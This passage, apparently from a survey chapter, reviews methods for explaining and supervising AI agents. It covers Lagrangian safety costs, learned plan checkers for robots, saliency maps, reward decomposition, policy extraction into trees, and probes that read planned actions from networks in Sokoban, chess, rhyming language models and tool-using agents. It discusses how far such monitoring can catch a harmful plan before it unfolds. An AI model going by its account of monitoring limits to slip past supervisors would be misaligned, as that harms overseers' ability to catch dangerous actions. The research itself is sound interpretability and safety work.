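A constrained Markov decision process limits a policy's expected total cost from the outset. If each collision has a cost of 1 and ends the run, that expected cost equals the probability of a collision, which must not exceed 0.075 over the whole patrol. With the uneven aisle, the rover has two ways to finish its work. The usual route uses 11 units of charge and has a collision probability of 0.0975. The detour through the dock uses 12 units and is assumed to carry no risk, to keep the example simple.

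A standard way to solve such problems replaces the limit with a price, called a *Lagrange multiplier* and written λ. The planner minimises

expected charge + λ × (collision probability − 0.075), with λ at least 0.

Leaving out the constant, the usual route scores 11 + 0.0975λ and the detour scores 12, so they tie when λ is 1 ÷ 0.0975, or about 10.3. The rover would always take the usual route and exceed the limit if λ were lower, and would always take the detour and leave its allowance unused if λ were higher. At the tie it can mix the two routes, and the best policy within the limit takes the usual route on 77% of patrols, for an average of 11.23 units. Learning algorithms search for this value by trial, raising λ when the agent exceeds the limit and lowering it when the agent is below it.

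*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the multiplier a *shadow price*, the rate at which the best achievable result would improve if the limit were looser. Its example minimises x² when x must be at least 1. The minimum is 1 and the multiplier is 2, so lowering the bound to 0.99 should reduce the minimum by about 0.02, and it does. *CLAUSE* (2025) uses the same property to value the computing budget of a question-answering system. For the rover, raising the permitted collision probability by one percentage point would save about 0.1 units of charge per patrol.

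λ follows from the limit of 0.075 and the extra charge the detour uses. It is not an estimate of the harm done when a drum falls over, though an operator could easily mistake it for one. A λ of 10.3 means that the rover chooses as if hitting a drum were as bad as using 10.3 units of charge, which is less than a full battery. Nobody running a nuclear store would agree to that, so the people who set the limit have a good reason to lower it.

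A shadow price is most informative when it is zero, which means that loosening the limit would gain nothing. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), a motion-planning method for automated driving, learns a separate multiplier for each state and treats zero as a sign that the state is safe and the constraint inactive. But these multipliers are estimates, and *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that using a neural network to predict one for every state amplifies the oscillations already common in this kind of training. Anyone who presents a learned multiplier as a rule's shadow price should first check that it has stabilized.

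Prices also do little to explain a particular action, because the agent chooses randomly between tied routes. *xSRL* (2024) gives a broader view by summarising a learned policy as a graph, with the estimated reward and cost of safety violations. The graph can reveal where an agent takes its risks, but the figures are again learned estimates.

### Reasons written by learned checkers

Shields and penalties both need someone to specify what counts as harm. A household robot that gets its plans from a language model may have no such specification, so researchers have trained other models to judge the plans. *PlanGuard* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that examines a picture of the scene, the instruction and the complete plan before the robot moves. In one example, the plan is to turn on a burner and then put napkins beside the stove. Each step looks harmless in the first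 picture, but together they could start a fire.

As in the two-metre passage, the danger here does not show up in any step examined alone. Chen and colleagues tested this on 100 plans, half of them safe, in which every separate step looked safe. The larger of their two checkers classified 67% of the plans correctly when given the whole plan and 56% when given one step at a time. Guessing would have scored 50%, so the checker still missed many dangers even with the whole plan. On the main test of 1,992 plans, the same checker was right 87.15% of the time, ahead of much larger general-purpose models.

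Those scores cover only the verdicts of "safe" and "unsafe". To save time, the checker writes its verdict first and adds a reason only on request, so the reason can't have helped to produce the verdict. It may still mention the hazard the model detected, but Chen and colleagues did not measure how often it does. With a shield, by contrast, the comparison between risk and threshold causes the block.

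*A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) evaluates both the verdicts and the corrections of a "Safety Inspector", which checks plans for a robot arm at a table. If a plan fails, the Inspector lists all the safety rules that apply to the scene and proposes a corrected plan. The planner receives the rules and tries again, and after three failures the system calls a person. Across three versions of the Inspector and 390 samples, 90.0% to 97.7% of the pass-or-fail decisions were correct. When the Inspector rightly failed a plan, its full correction matched the expected one in only 35.3% to 67.1% of cases.

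An exact match is a strict test, because a correction can differ from the expected one and still be adequate. The gap still matters to an operator, who must act on both the verdict and the correction. If a checker stops the robot because of a bottle near its arm but reports the scissors as the hazard, she may move the scissors and restart the robot with the bottle still there. Wu and colleagues state that their method does not replace formal verification or collision avoidance.

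Formal methods can also help explain plans that language models write. *VASO* (Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) translates such plans into a form that can be examined by a *model checker*, a program that searches all possible executions for a rule violation. One rule is that a robot must stop at the next step after it observes a person. If the plan can break this rule, the checker returns a counterexample, a sequence of states in which the robot sees someone and keeps moving. *VASO* uses these counterexamples to improve the instructions that guide later plans, and it achieved 97.2% compliance with the rules on a ground robot and a quadcopter. An operator could also read a counterexample as an explanation. But the explanation depends on software that labels each state correctly, and a language model generates that software too. If the software fails to label a state "person observed", the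 checker will miss the violation.

A simpler approach attaches a danger condition to each action. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) does this in a benchmark of 12,279 tasks. For example, putting a knife on a table counts as dangerous only if a child is near the table. The program that checks a plan can therefore report which action was dangerous and which condition made it so. It also gives the same result every time, which a language-model judge may not. Such checks are needed because even the best of 23 planners, which failed to find a workable plan for only 0.4% of the harder tasks, produced a dangerous plan for more than a quarter of them. However, the program can detect only the dangers that someone has written down, so it would miss many in a real kitchen.

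The waste store would have both kinds of hazard. The rover's designers can give its model the position of every drum and the chance of sliding on each metre of floor, so the rover can compute the risk of a whole passage before it sets out. A learned checker might notice a hazard no one had thought to include, such as a ladder leaning against a stack. The rover should stop for either warning, but for the ladder it should also ask the operator to check the camera and say how often the checker is wrong.

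## Explaining learned policies that contain no written plan

An explanation can start from a planner's route, a map or a shield's table of risks. Many agents have none of these, only a policy they learned by trial and error.

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts its policy to raise its total reward. Many such agents learn a *Q-function*, usually stored in a neural network. Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. The agent normally takes the action with the highest value. Suppose engineers replace the waste-store rover's planner with a learned policy. At A, the network gives 80 for the drive to C and 60 for the drive to B, so the rover goes to C. Each number is a prediction of the total reward for the rest of the patrol, but the operator can't tell from the numbers why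 C is better or where the rover will go after C.

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers that explain a whole policy, a stretch of behaviour or a single action. It covers papers up to 2024, and many of the best-known experiments are older and used video games. Methods made for planners could also help. Baier and colleagues consider model reconciliation as relevant to learned agents as to planners, but report that very little work has adapted it.

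### Which inputs mattered

A *saliency map* is a form of input attribution for images. It highlights the parts that most affect a network's output. One way to make one is to blur a small patch, measure how much the output changes, and repeat across the image. People then infer from the bright areas what the agent is doing.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found 46 claims based on saliency maps in 11 papers. All 46 treated the bright areas of the map as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also explained its behaviour. Only three were accompanied by any further experiment. Some were impossible to test, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

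Atrey and colleagues then tested three such explanations by changing the game. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and a gap in the wall, called a tunnel, lets the ball through to the bricks at the top. A map that highlighted the area around a tunnel suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the map should also have highlighted a tunnel elsewhere. But when they moved or mirrored the bricks, the highlighted pattern changed, so it depended heavily on where the tunnel was.

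The second test concerned Amidar, a maze game in which the displayed score was often as bright on the map as the player's figure. The researchers froze the score, counted it down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. The agent did worse to varying degrees, typically because it died early, but the brightness of the score hardly changed. The map correctly showed that the score affected the agent, but not how. In the third test, enemies had seemed to grow brighter as they approached the player. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed no meaningful relationship between distance and brightness, and moving the enemies closer had almost no effect.

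These results cover only two games and one type of agent, so they don't establish that every saliency map misleads, but they do show that a convincing interpretation of a map needs to be tested separately. If the rover's map highlighted the stack beside the A–B aisle, the policy might be avoiding the stack or steering by it. An engineer could find out which by moving the stack in a simulator and watching the route, and that experiment works just as well without the map. Like other forms of input attribution, the map also doesn't show what the rover will do several steps later.

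### Which rewards mattered

Designers often build a reward from several parts, such as points for finishing a job and penalties for collisions. Ordinary training adds these parts together before the agent learns from them. *Reward decomposition* keeps them separate, so that

Q(s, a) = the sum of Q_c(s, a) over every type of reward c.

Suppose the rover also delivers sample jars, earning less the later they arrive. It can take a narrow aisle or a detour.

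| Action | Delivery | Collision risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Narrow aisle | 8 | −5 | 3 |
| 2. Detour | 5 | −1 | 4 |

The rover takes the detour because, compared with the aisle, the detour loses 3 points on delivery but gains 4 from lower collision risk. The operator gets this contrastive explanation without a second search because the network has already estimated the scores for both actions.

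With many types of reward, a full list of differences becomes hard to read. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues shorten the list to the fewest advantages that outweigh all the disadvantages combined. They then add the fewest disadvantages needed to show why each of those advantages is necessary. Suppose the detour also gains 1 point on radiation and loses 0.5 on battery use. The disadvantages now total 3.5, and the collision advantage of 4 outweighs them on its own. The short explanation is therefore that lower collision risk outweighs slower delivery, and it omits radiation and battery use.

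Ignoring discounting, a collision score of −5 could mean a 5% chance of a 100-point collision or a 0.5% chance of a 1,000-point one, so an operator can't tell from the score how likely a collision is. The rover's choice also depends on how large the designers make the collision penalty. If they halved it, the aisle would score 5.5 and the detour 4.5, and the rover would drive past the drums.

Decomposing a reward can show designers that it isn't working as they intended. In a simulated Moon lander, Juozapaitis and colleagues found that the agent's choices depended almost entirely on "shaping" rewards, which designers add to guide learning. Near the landing pad, where preventing a crash should have mattered most, the agent's choice depended instead on its speed and its distance from the pad.

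Each score covers the agent's whole future but doesn't give the order of events. A collision score of −1 could come from a crash at the next corner or at the last. The scores can also be wrong about what the agent will do. One early training method updates the score for each type of reward as if the agent would choose all later actions to maximize that type alone. In a small grid world, an agent trained this way stood directly below a treasure and kept driving into a wall. Its "gold" score was based on fetching some gold later, and its "treasure" score on still collecting the treasure, but it did neither. Because these scores determined the agent's choice, an explanation that reported them would have given the real basis for the decision but a false prediction of what the agent would go on to do.

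The remedy is to update every score using the action the agent as a whole would take next. Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that the scores then converge to the correct values when the agent stores them in a table. The proof doesn't extend to neural networks, although the scores came close to the correct values in the grid world.

In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) tested whether such scores help people. They asked 127 people about agents driving on a simulated highway and 159 about agents playing Pac-Man. Participants judged which of two rewards an agent prioritised, such as speed or keeping to the right-hand lane. Those who saw bar charts of the scores did better in both studies. But the charts come close to displaying the answer, and Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the method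 may have suited the task too well. They also trained their agents with the early method, which could have made the charts a less reliable guide to later behaviour. The studies did not test this.

### The most consequential moments

People can also learn about a policy by watching it, but most of what an agent does is uneventful. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, describe an algorithm that picks out the moments when the choice of action matters most. It scores each state by

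I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a),

the gap between the agent's best and worst actions. On open floor, where every drive is worth between 78 and 80, the rover's score is 2. At A, where the drive to C is worth 80 and the drive to B is worth 60, it is 20 if the drive home falls somewhere between. The algorithm would therefore show the operator what the rover does at A.

In the experiments, the algorithm selected five clips from 50 simulated games of Pac-Man. Each clip covered 40 steps, including 10 after the important moment. Participants watched clips of two agents with different amounts of training and chose one to play on their behalf. In the first study, the 40 participants chose the better player more often after watching these clips than after watching random clips or the opening of a game. The openings were especially misleading, apparently because the best agent took more risks early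 on. The advantage over random clips was significant for only one of the three pairs of agents, but in a second study with 48 people it was significant for all three. A version of the algorithm that avoids near-identical clips helped further with the hardest pair.

Participants' confidence didn't reliably match their accuracy. Amir and Amir suggest that people may think a short summary is enough because they don't know what it left out. The benefit also varies with the task. In Septon and colleagues' studies, the selected moments helped with Pac-Man but made no significant difference in the highway task.

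These clips show several steps in a row, which saliency maps and reward charts don't. But the clips record past simulations, so they don't show what will happen on today's patrol. If no drum fell in the simulator, no clip will show how the rover responds to a falling drum.

A more serious weakness for safety work is that the formula relies on the agent's own value estimates. Amir and Amir warn that a poor agent may not recognise the states that people consider important. If the rover's network has never learned that drums are dangerous, it might assign the drive to B a value of 79. If the drive home has nearly the same value, the score at A falls to about 1, and the operator never sees the clip that would have worried her most. The formula can also rate too many states as important. The rover could steer into a drum almost anywhere in the store, so the worst action has a very low value even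 when the policy would never choose it. For Pac-Man, Septon and colleagues instead used the gap between the values of the best and second-best actions.

### Copying a policy into a tree

A surrogate policy is a simple model trained to imitate a complex one. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, which copies a neural network's policy into a decision tree:

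1. Run the network and record the action it takes in each state.
2. Train a tree on these records, sampling more often from states where the wrong action would lose the most reward.
3. Let the tree act, and label each state it reaches with the action that the network would have taken there.
4. Add these to the records, train a new tree and repeat. At the end, keep the tree that performs best.

The second step weights each state by the value of following the network's policy minus the value of the worst action. For an agent that always takes its highest-valued action, this weight equals the HIGHLIGHTS score. The third step is needed because a tree's mistakes can lead it into states that the network never visits.

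The weighting made the trees much smaller. On the video game Pong, VIPER matched the network's perfect score with a tree of 769 nodes, while the older method without weighting needed 7,967. Balancing a pole on a cart needed only three nodes. The Pong network worked from images, but the tree received positions and speeds that other software had extracted.

Trees also make it easier to prove things about a policy. Bastani and colleagues built a simplified Pong with a single paddle and extracted a tree of 31 nodes that played perfectly in tests. They wrote the tree and the physics of the game as logical formulas and used a solver to check whether the ball could ever get past the paddle. The solver showed that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and might miss. After the researchers either added a rule at the top of the tree or made the paddle slightly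 longer, the solver proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses.

That proof covers every later step of the game, so a tree can reveal a great deal about the future, but only when combined with a model of the world. The tree gives the action for the present state, and the model predicts which state comes next. Bastani and colleagues had no such model for the original Pong, so they couldn't attempt the same proof.

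### What 99% agreement leaves out

A surrogate tree that agrees with the rover's network on 99% of decisions may still explain the network poorly. The figure depends on which states the test included, and it counts every disagreement equally.

Suppose a drum falls in the aisle between C and B on one patrol in 25. With four drives per patrol, the rover meets a fallen drum on one drive in 100. The tree would have the rover turn back, but the network has it try to squeeze past. The tree and the network match on the other 99% of drives. An inspector who reads the tree will conclude that the rover turns back for fallen drums, when it risks a collision on 4% of its patrols.

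Bastani and colleagues use a similar case to show why simply matching the best policy's decisions is a poor training target. An agent starts in the middle of a row of squares. Suppose the row has 99 squares on each side of the agent, with a prize of 300 points just below the second-to-last square on the left and a prize of slightly less than 300 points on the last square on the right. The best policy goes left and then down to the prize. A policy that always goes left agrees with the best policy on 99 of its 100 decisions, but it passes the prize and earns nothing. A policy that always goes right earns almost the maximum, even though it agrees with the best policy on only one decision in 100.

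VIPER's weighting addresses this as a performance problem, but it is less help in guaranteeing faithfulness, because the policy that always moves right performs well and yet describes the best policy very badly. Equal scores don't guarantee faithfulness either. In simplified Pong, the tree and the network both scored perfectly in tests, but the tree had a losing case that the network did not. Bastani and colleagues' proof is about the tree, and they add that they cannot tell whether the network has other losing cases.

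VIPER also computes the weights from the network's own value estimates. If the network rates a dangerous drive almost as highly as a safe one, VIPER gives that state little weight, so the tree may be least accurate in the states where an inspector most needs it to be right.

Most of the missing 1% could be trivial, but that needs evidence. Testers should report agreement separately for dangerous states, and they should identify those states without using the network's values. Where a shield has a world model, testers could use its list of critical and dangerous states. Even then, finding no disagreements in 300 independent tests would still be compatible with a true disagreement rate of about 1%.

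Small disagreements between the tree and the network also add up when people use the tree to predict many steps ahead. If each step had an independent 1% chance of disagreement, the two would agree on all of the next 50 steps only about 60% of the time.

All these problems disappear if the tree controls the agent and the network is used only for training. The tree is then the policy, so a proof about the tree applies to the agent itself. The tree may perform somewhat worse than the network. On a simulated running robot, VIPER's tree scored 4,014 and the network scored 4,189.

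### Policies that are readable from the start

That tree for the running robot had 9,757 nodes, too many for anyone to take in. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the same objection to VIPER's deep trees, arguing that a person can't work through the tests behind an action unaided, even though a computer can always list them. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best possible balance between size and performance, so some of their size is avoidable. Users may also prefer explanations that aren't trees. In a study reported in *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), people rated explanations based on a few "strategic states" as more complete and easier to understand than a VIPER-style tree.

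Another approach is to learn a readable policy directly, as a short program or set of rules. A *programmatic policy* for the rover might be:

- If there is an unread waypoint at the end of a permitted aisle, drive to the nearest one, in alphabetical order if two are equally near.
- Otherwise, return to the dock.

On the usual map, a reader can work out that these rules send the rover from the dock to A, C, B and back to the dock, using 11 units of charge. A careful reader can also find a fault in the rules, which is that none of them depends on charge. If a drum blocks the aisle between C and B, the rover returns from C to the dock with 5 units left. Because B is still unread and the aisle from the dock is permitted, the rover sets out again. It reaches B with 2 units and needs 3 to get back. A neural network could have the same fault, but nobody would find it by reading its weights.

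Policies written as programs still seem to be unusual. Saulières lists 54 works whose policies are readable from the start, but only three use programs. Twenty use hierarchies of smaller policies, not all of which were designed to be explained. Another 34 works build surrogates, half of them decision trees.

Readable rules may also depend on unreadable components. Much recent work assumes that a neural network has already turned camera images into a list of objects, according to *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*. The rover's first rule refers to a "permitted aisle". If a network estimates the clearance from a camera image, the rule is only as reliable as that estimate. An operator could understand the program perfectly and still be surprised when the rover fails to detect a drum.

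### Causes and later actions

People often explain an action by what it leads to. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) built explanations of this kind for agents that have no model of their environment. A designer draws a graph of which quantities affect which others, and through which actions. During training, the software learns equations for the size of each effect. To explain an action, it follows the graph from that action to the rewards and reports the first and last links in the chain. To explain why the agent didn't do something else, it compares the chain for the chosen action with the chain for the alternative.

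In the strategy game StarCraft II, a user could ask why the agent built a supply depot instead of a barracks. The answer was that the agent needed more supply depots to destroy more enemy units and buildings. The software produced this answer by comparing the agent's one depot with the optimal number from the equations, which was three.

Madumal and colleagues divided 120 people into four equal groups and asked each person to predict the agent's next action in eight situations. Participants earned two points for a correct prediction and one for answering "I don't know".

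| Explanation shown | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| None | 8.53 |
| Variables relevant to the action | 8.97 |
| Detailed causal chain | 10.20 |
| Simpler causal chain | 10.90 |

Only the simpler causal chain was significantly better than the first two conditions. The gain was modest, since someone who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8. The explanations had no significant effect on trust. People also predicted only the next action, so the test doesn't show whether they could foresee a longer sequence.

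*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) identifies a deeper problem with this method. The equations describe the environment, so they explain why an action is a good idea, which may not be why the agent chose it. The paper's own method therefore takes its reasons from a surrogate decision tree and uses the causal graph to discard irrelevant ones. This again raises the question of whether the tree agrees with the agent in the cases that matter.

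The same paper addresses later steps directly. Its researchers collected 240 explanations of an agent's behaviour from 30 people and found that many mentioned a future action that the present one made possible. They trained a second network to predict that later action from the sequence of actions so far. An explanation for the rover might be that it is returning to the dock to recharge, which will allow it to drive to B. In a study with 90 people, these explanations gave better results than two simpler methods.

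This is the only one of these methods that includes a later step in the reason for the present one. But the second network learns from records of past behaviour, so its explanation is a forecast. If the rover has nearly always gone to B after charging, the explanation may include B on a day when the policy would go elsewhere. Even a correct forecast doesn't show that the rover chose to recharge in order to reach B. To establish that, researchers would have to find the later step represented in the rover's own network when the rover turns toward the dock, and show that this representation affects the choice.

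## Finding plans inside neural networks

Researchers have looked for plans inside networks that push boxes, play chess and write verse. Their main tool is the *probe*, a small model trained to predict a given quantity from a network's internal activity. A linear probe scores each possible answer, such as "left" or "right", by multiplying the numbers at one place in the network by learned weights and adding up the results.

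### What would show that a network has a plan

Suppose the waste-store rover runs on a learned policy and is about to leave the dock. It has an internal plan to drive from A to C if three conditions hold:

1. A probe can read the later drive from the network's activity at the dock.
2. Altering that activity alters the later drives in the way the probe predicts.
3. The plan forms before the rover needs it, early enough to affect the steps that lead up to the drive.

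Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, add a third condition, that an agent must evaluate its plans by predicting their consequences. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, treat that as a separate matter. They say that a network "causally represents" a plan if it meets the first two conditions, and reserve the word *search* for generating several plans and choosing the best. This distinction matters for explanation because if a network holds one plan and never compared it with another, examining the network can't explain why the agent didn't choose a different plan.

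Meeting only the first condition is weak evidence of planning. If the rover always drives from the dock to A, C, B and back to the dock, a probe could predict all four drives from any sign that a patrol has begun, even if the network chooses each drive only when the previous one ends. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of the later numbers, but the model doesn't need to plan to produce them.

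A probe might also compute the answer itself from a copy of the input. To rule this out, researchers train comparison probes on the raw input or on a network with random weights. Even if the information is in the network, the network may not use it, and researchers can settle this only by altering the network's activity. However, different alterations can produce the same behaviour, so a successful one need not recreate a state that the model naturally uses, as *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) points out.

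### Agents that push boxes

The best evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Guez and colleagues trained a network to play it by trial and error, without giving it a model of the game. The network solved more levels when it had extra time to compute before its first move. In Taufeeque and colleagues' version, six idle steps at the start raised the success rate by 4.7%. This looks like planning, but a large collection of habits might also benefit from extra computation.

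Bush and colleagues trained two kinds of probe on such an agent. For each square of the board, one predicts the direction from which the agent will next step onto that square, and the other predicts the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either probe can also predict "never". Each probe uses only the 32 numbers that one layer of the network stores for that square, yet both kinds did far better than probes that used the board itself. The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, though sometimes an arrow was missing.

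The researchers then tried to change the plan. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and added the probe's pattern for "never" to the network's activity along the short route and its pattern for a direction at the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent went on to solve the level by the long route. Edits to the agent's own path succeeded in 90.1% to 98.8% of cases, depending on the layer, and edits to a box's path succeeded in 56.2% to 80.6%. Random patterns of similar size succeeded on average in about 28% to 34% of cases for the agent's path and 4% to 32% for a box's, so some of the effect would come from any disturbance to the network.

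Evidence also suggests that the plan forms early. When Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps, the probes' readings steadily came closer to its later actions. In some levels, the readings first showed a short but blocked route, then switched to a longer one that worked.

Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test on difficult standard levels instead of specially built ones. Their box probe could predict pushes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. The table gives each probe's F1 score, which falls if the probe misses real cases or reports false ones. It also shows how often an edit based on that probe changed the agent's action as intended. The best case counts an edit as successful if at least one of the possible alternatives worked.

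| What the probe reads | F1 score (out of 100) | Edits that worked, average | Edits that worked, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box comes next | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target comes next | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

Only the box probe gave much control. An operator who saw the agent-direction readings could have forecast the agent's path fairly well, but would have had little reason to think that those readings caused it. Bush and colleagues got much higher figures for the agent's path, but they used simpler levels, edited a whole route and kept repeating the edit. Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the current square in the harder levels. When they stopped editing, the agent usually formed a better plan and followed it.

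*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains why the probes controlled the agent so unevenly. The network stores its plan in particular *channels*, each a grid with one number per square. A high number in a "down" channel means that if a box is on that square, the agent will push it down. The probes had used both these channels and others that were only correlated with them. Editing the plan channels directly raised the best-case success rate from 20.7% to 53.2% for the agent's direction and from 82.5% to 86.3% for the boxes. The rate for the agent's direction is still low partly because its channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box.

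Erasing what the 59 channels that hold the plan had stored from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to 37 other channels cut it by 10.5%. The number of channels doesn't explain the difference, because erasing a random 37 of the 59 still cut the share by 41.3%.

The channels also show how the agent arrives at a route. The network extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Where a path hits a wall, negative numbers spread back along it and erase it. If two paths compete for the same box, the stronger suppresses the weaker. The 2024 study had found no sign that the network rated whole plans and picked the best, and the later study suggests it doesn't need to. Short paths tend to win because they connect first, even though the network stores no number for the length of a path.

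This allows unusually faithful explanations, though an operator would find some of them unsatisfying. In one level with two equally good routes, the choice resulted from the network's weights slightly favouring "down" over "right". The waste-store planner also chose arbitrarily between two 11-unit tours, taking the first on its list. The neural network results come from a model with only 1.29 million parameters, but the researchers found the same mechanisms in four others that they trained independently.

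### Look-ahead in chess

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a program that searches through possible moves. The researchers removed the search program and kept the network, which has 109 million parameters. The network picks a move in a single pass, so any look-ahead had to happen inside it.

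A probe trained on the network predicted where the player's next piece would land after the opponent had replied. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

To test whether the network used this information, they ran it on a puzzle and on a slightly altered version with a different best move. They then copied the network's activity for one square from the altered puzzle into the original, a method called *activation patching*. On average, patching the square of that later move reduced the network's preference for the right move by an amount equivalent to a fall in probability from 50% to 13%. No other square had nearly as large an effect, except the altered square and the square of the immediate move.

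The researchers also found a single connection that carries information from the later move back to the present one. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting just this one of about 1.5 million similar numbers to zero had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%.

The puzzles were far from typical. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 and kept the 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network did not, because these were the most likely to need look-ahead. Many involve sacrifices, and the results are weaker where the opponent doesn't capture the piece that made the first move. They examined only one line of play and didn't test whether the network compares several. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that Leela can process positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line, but that this depends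 heavily on the position.

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that the network's learned priors, the general preferences it picked up in training, can override its look-ahead. A plan decoded from such a network might therefore be one it computed but does not play.

### Rhymes in language models

A language model writes one word, or part of a word, at a time. Rhyming is a convenient test of whether it plans, because the model has to end a line with a particular sound several words later. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

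The researchers trained a second model to reproduce the first one's computation with *features*, components that often stand for a recognisable idea. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the first model had written the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that led up to "habit". They also injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. The same kind of edit at other points in the text had no effect.

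This satisfies all three conditions, because the planned word exists in advance and shapes the words before it. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Across all their studies, the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Later results from openly available models are less consistent. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested three families of models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from activity at the line break. The researchers then patched in activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the lines switched to the new rhyme, though this figure comes from only five pairs of couplets. In every other model, patching at the line break had almost no effect, so those models weren't using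 any rhyme information the probes had found there. They relied throughout on the last word of the first line, so they could look up the sound when they needed it.

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion. They tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and changed the rhyme in all of them by altering activity at the end of the first line. To test whether the earlier words of the second line led up to the rhyme, they deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model finish the second line. Every model restored the rhyme more often than chance. Maar and colleagues call this kind of planning universal.

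Hanna and Ameisen also changed the rhyme by editing the end of the first line, in Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. But the words leading up to the new rhyme didn't seem to help the models reach it. With the edit active, a model was as likely to reach the new rhyme from its original line as from the line it had written under the edit. They did find planning over a shorter distance. When the 14-billion-parameter model completes "Someone who handles financial records is", a feature for "accountant" is already active and makes it write "an" instead of "a".

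The dispute is mainly about the words in between. Those matter most for safety, because a supervisor can catch a harmful plan early only by recognising the harmless-looking steps that lead up to it. If a model doesn't choose those steps with the end in mind, there is no plan to find until the last moment.

A newer method describes a network's activity in ordinary sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), one language model turns the activity into text and another tries to rebuild the activity from that text alone. The two are trained together to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible. At the end of the carrot line, the method's description of Claude Opus 4.6's activity mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the text, converted both versions back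 into activity and added the difference to the model's activity. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

An operator could read such descriptions without training a separate probe for each question. However, the training doesn't require them to be true, and some contain demonstrably false details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that the general theme is usually right even when the specifics are wrong. A description can therefore give an auditor a lead, but it isn't reliable enough for an operator who needs to know which aisle the rover will take.

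### Agents that use tools

A *language-model agent* is a large language model that acts through tools over many steps, for example by searching the web or editing files. Its plan would be a sequence of such actions, but so far researchers have mostly read just the next action from the model's internals. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) shows that probes on six models could predict quite reliably, before the model had written anything, whether it would fail a task without a tool. The probes detect information about the task, which the model may not act on.

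*SPORK* (2026) predicts which tool a model will call without using a probe. It makes the model start a tool call almost immediately and compares the result with what the model does when left alone. With Qwen3-32B, the tool's name matched in 74.6% to 99.6% of cases, depending on the test, but the exact details of the call matched in only 7.6% to 83.9%. On the test with the 7.6% figure, the details matched in 61.0% of cases four-fifths of the way through the model's written reasoning and in 97.5% at the end. An operator might therefore learn early that an agent is about to delete a file, but find out which file only much later.

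Longer sequences are harder to read. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested probes on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, as it moved through a grid. The best probe predicted the next move correctly 66% of the time, but the best result for the next five moves together was 7%. That is far better than guessing, which would succeed about once in a thousand attempts, but still far too inaccurate for supervision. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) also finds that models plan only a short way ahead while writing out their reasoning.

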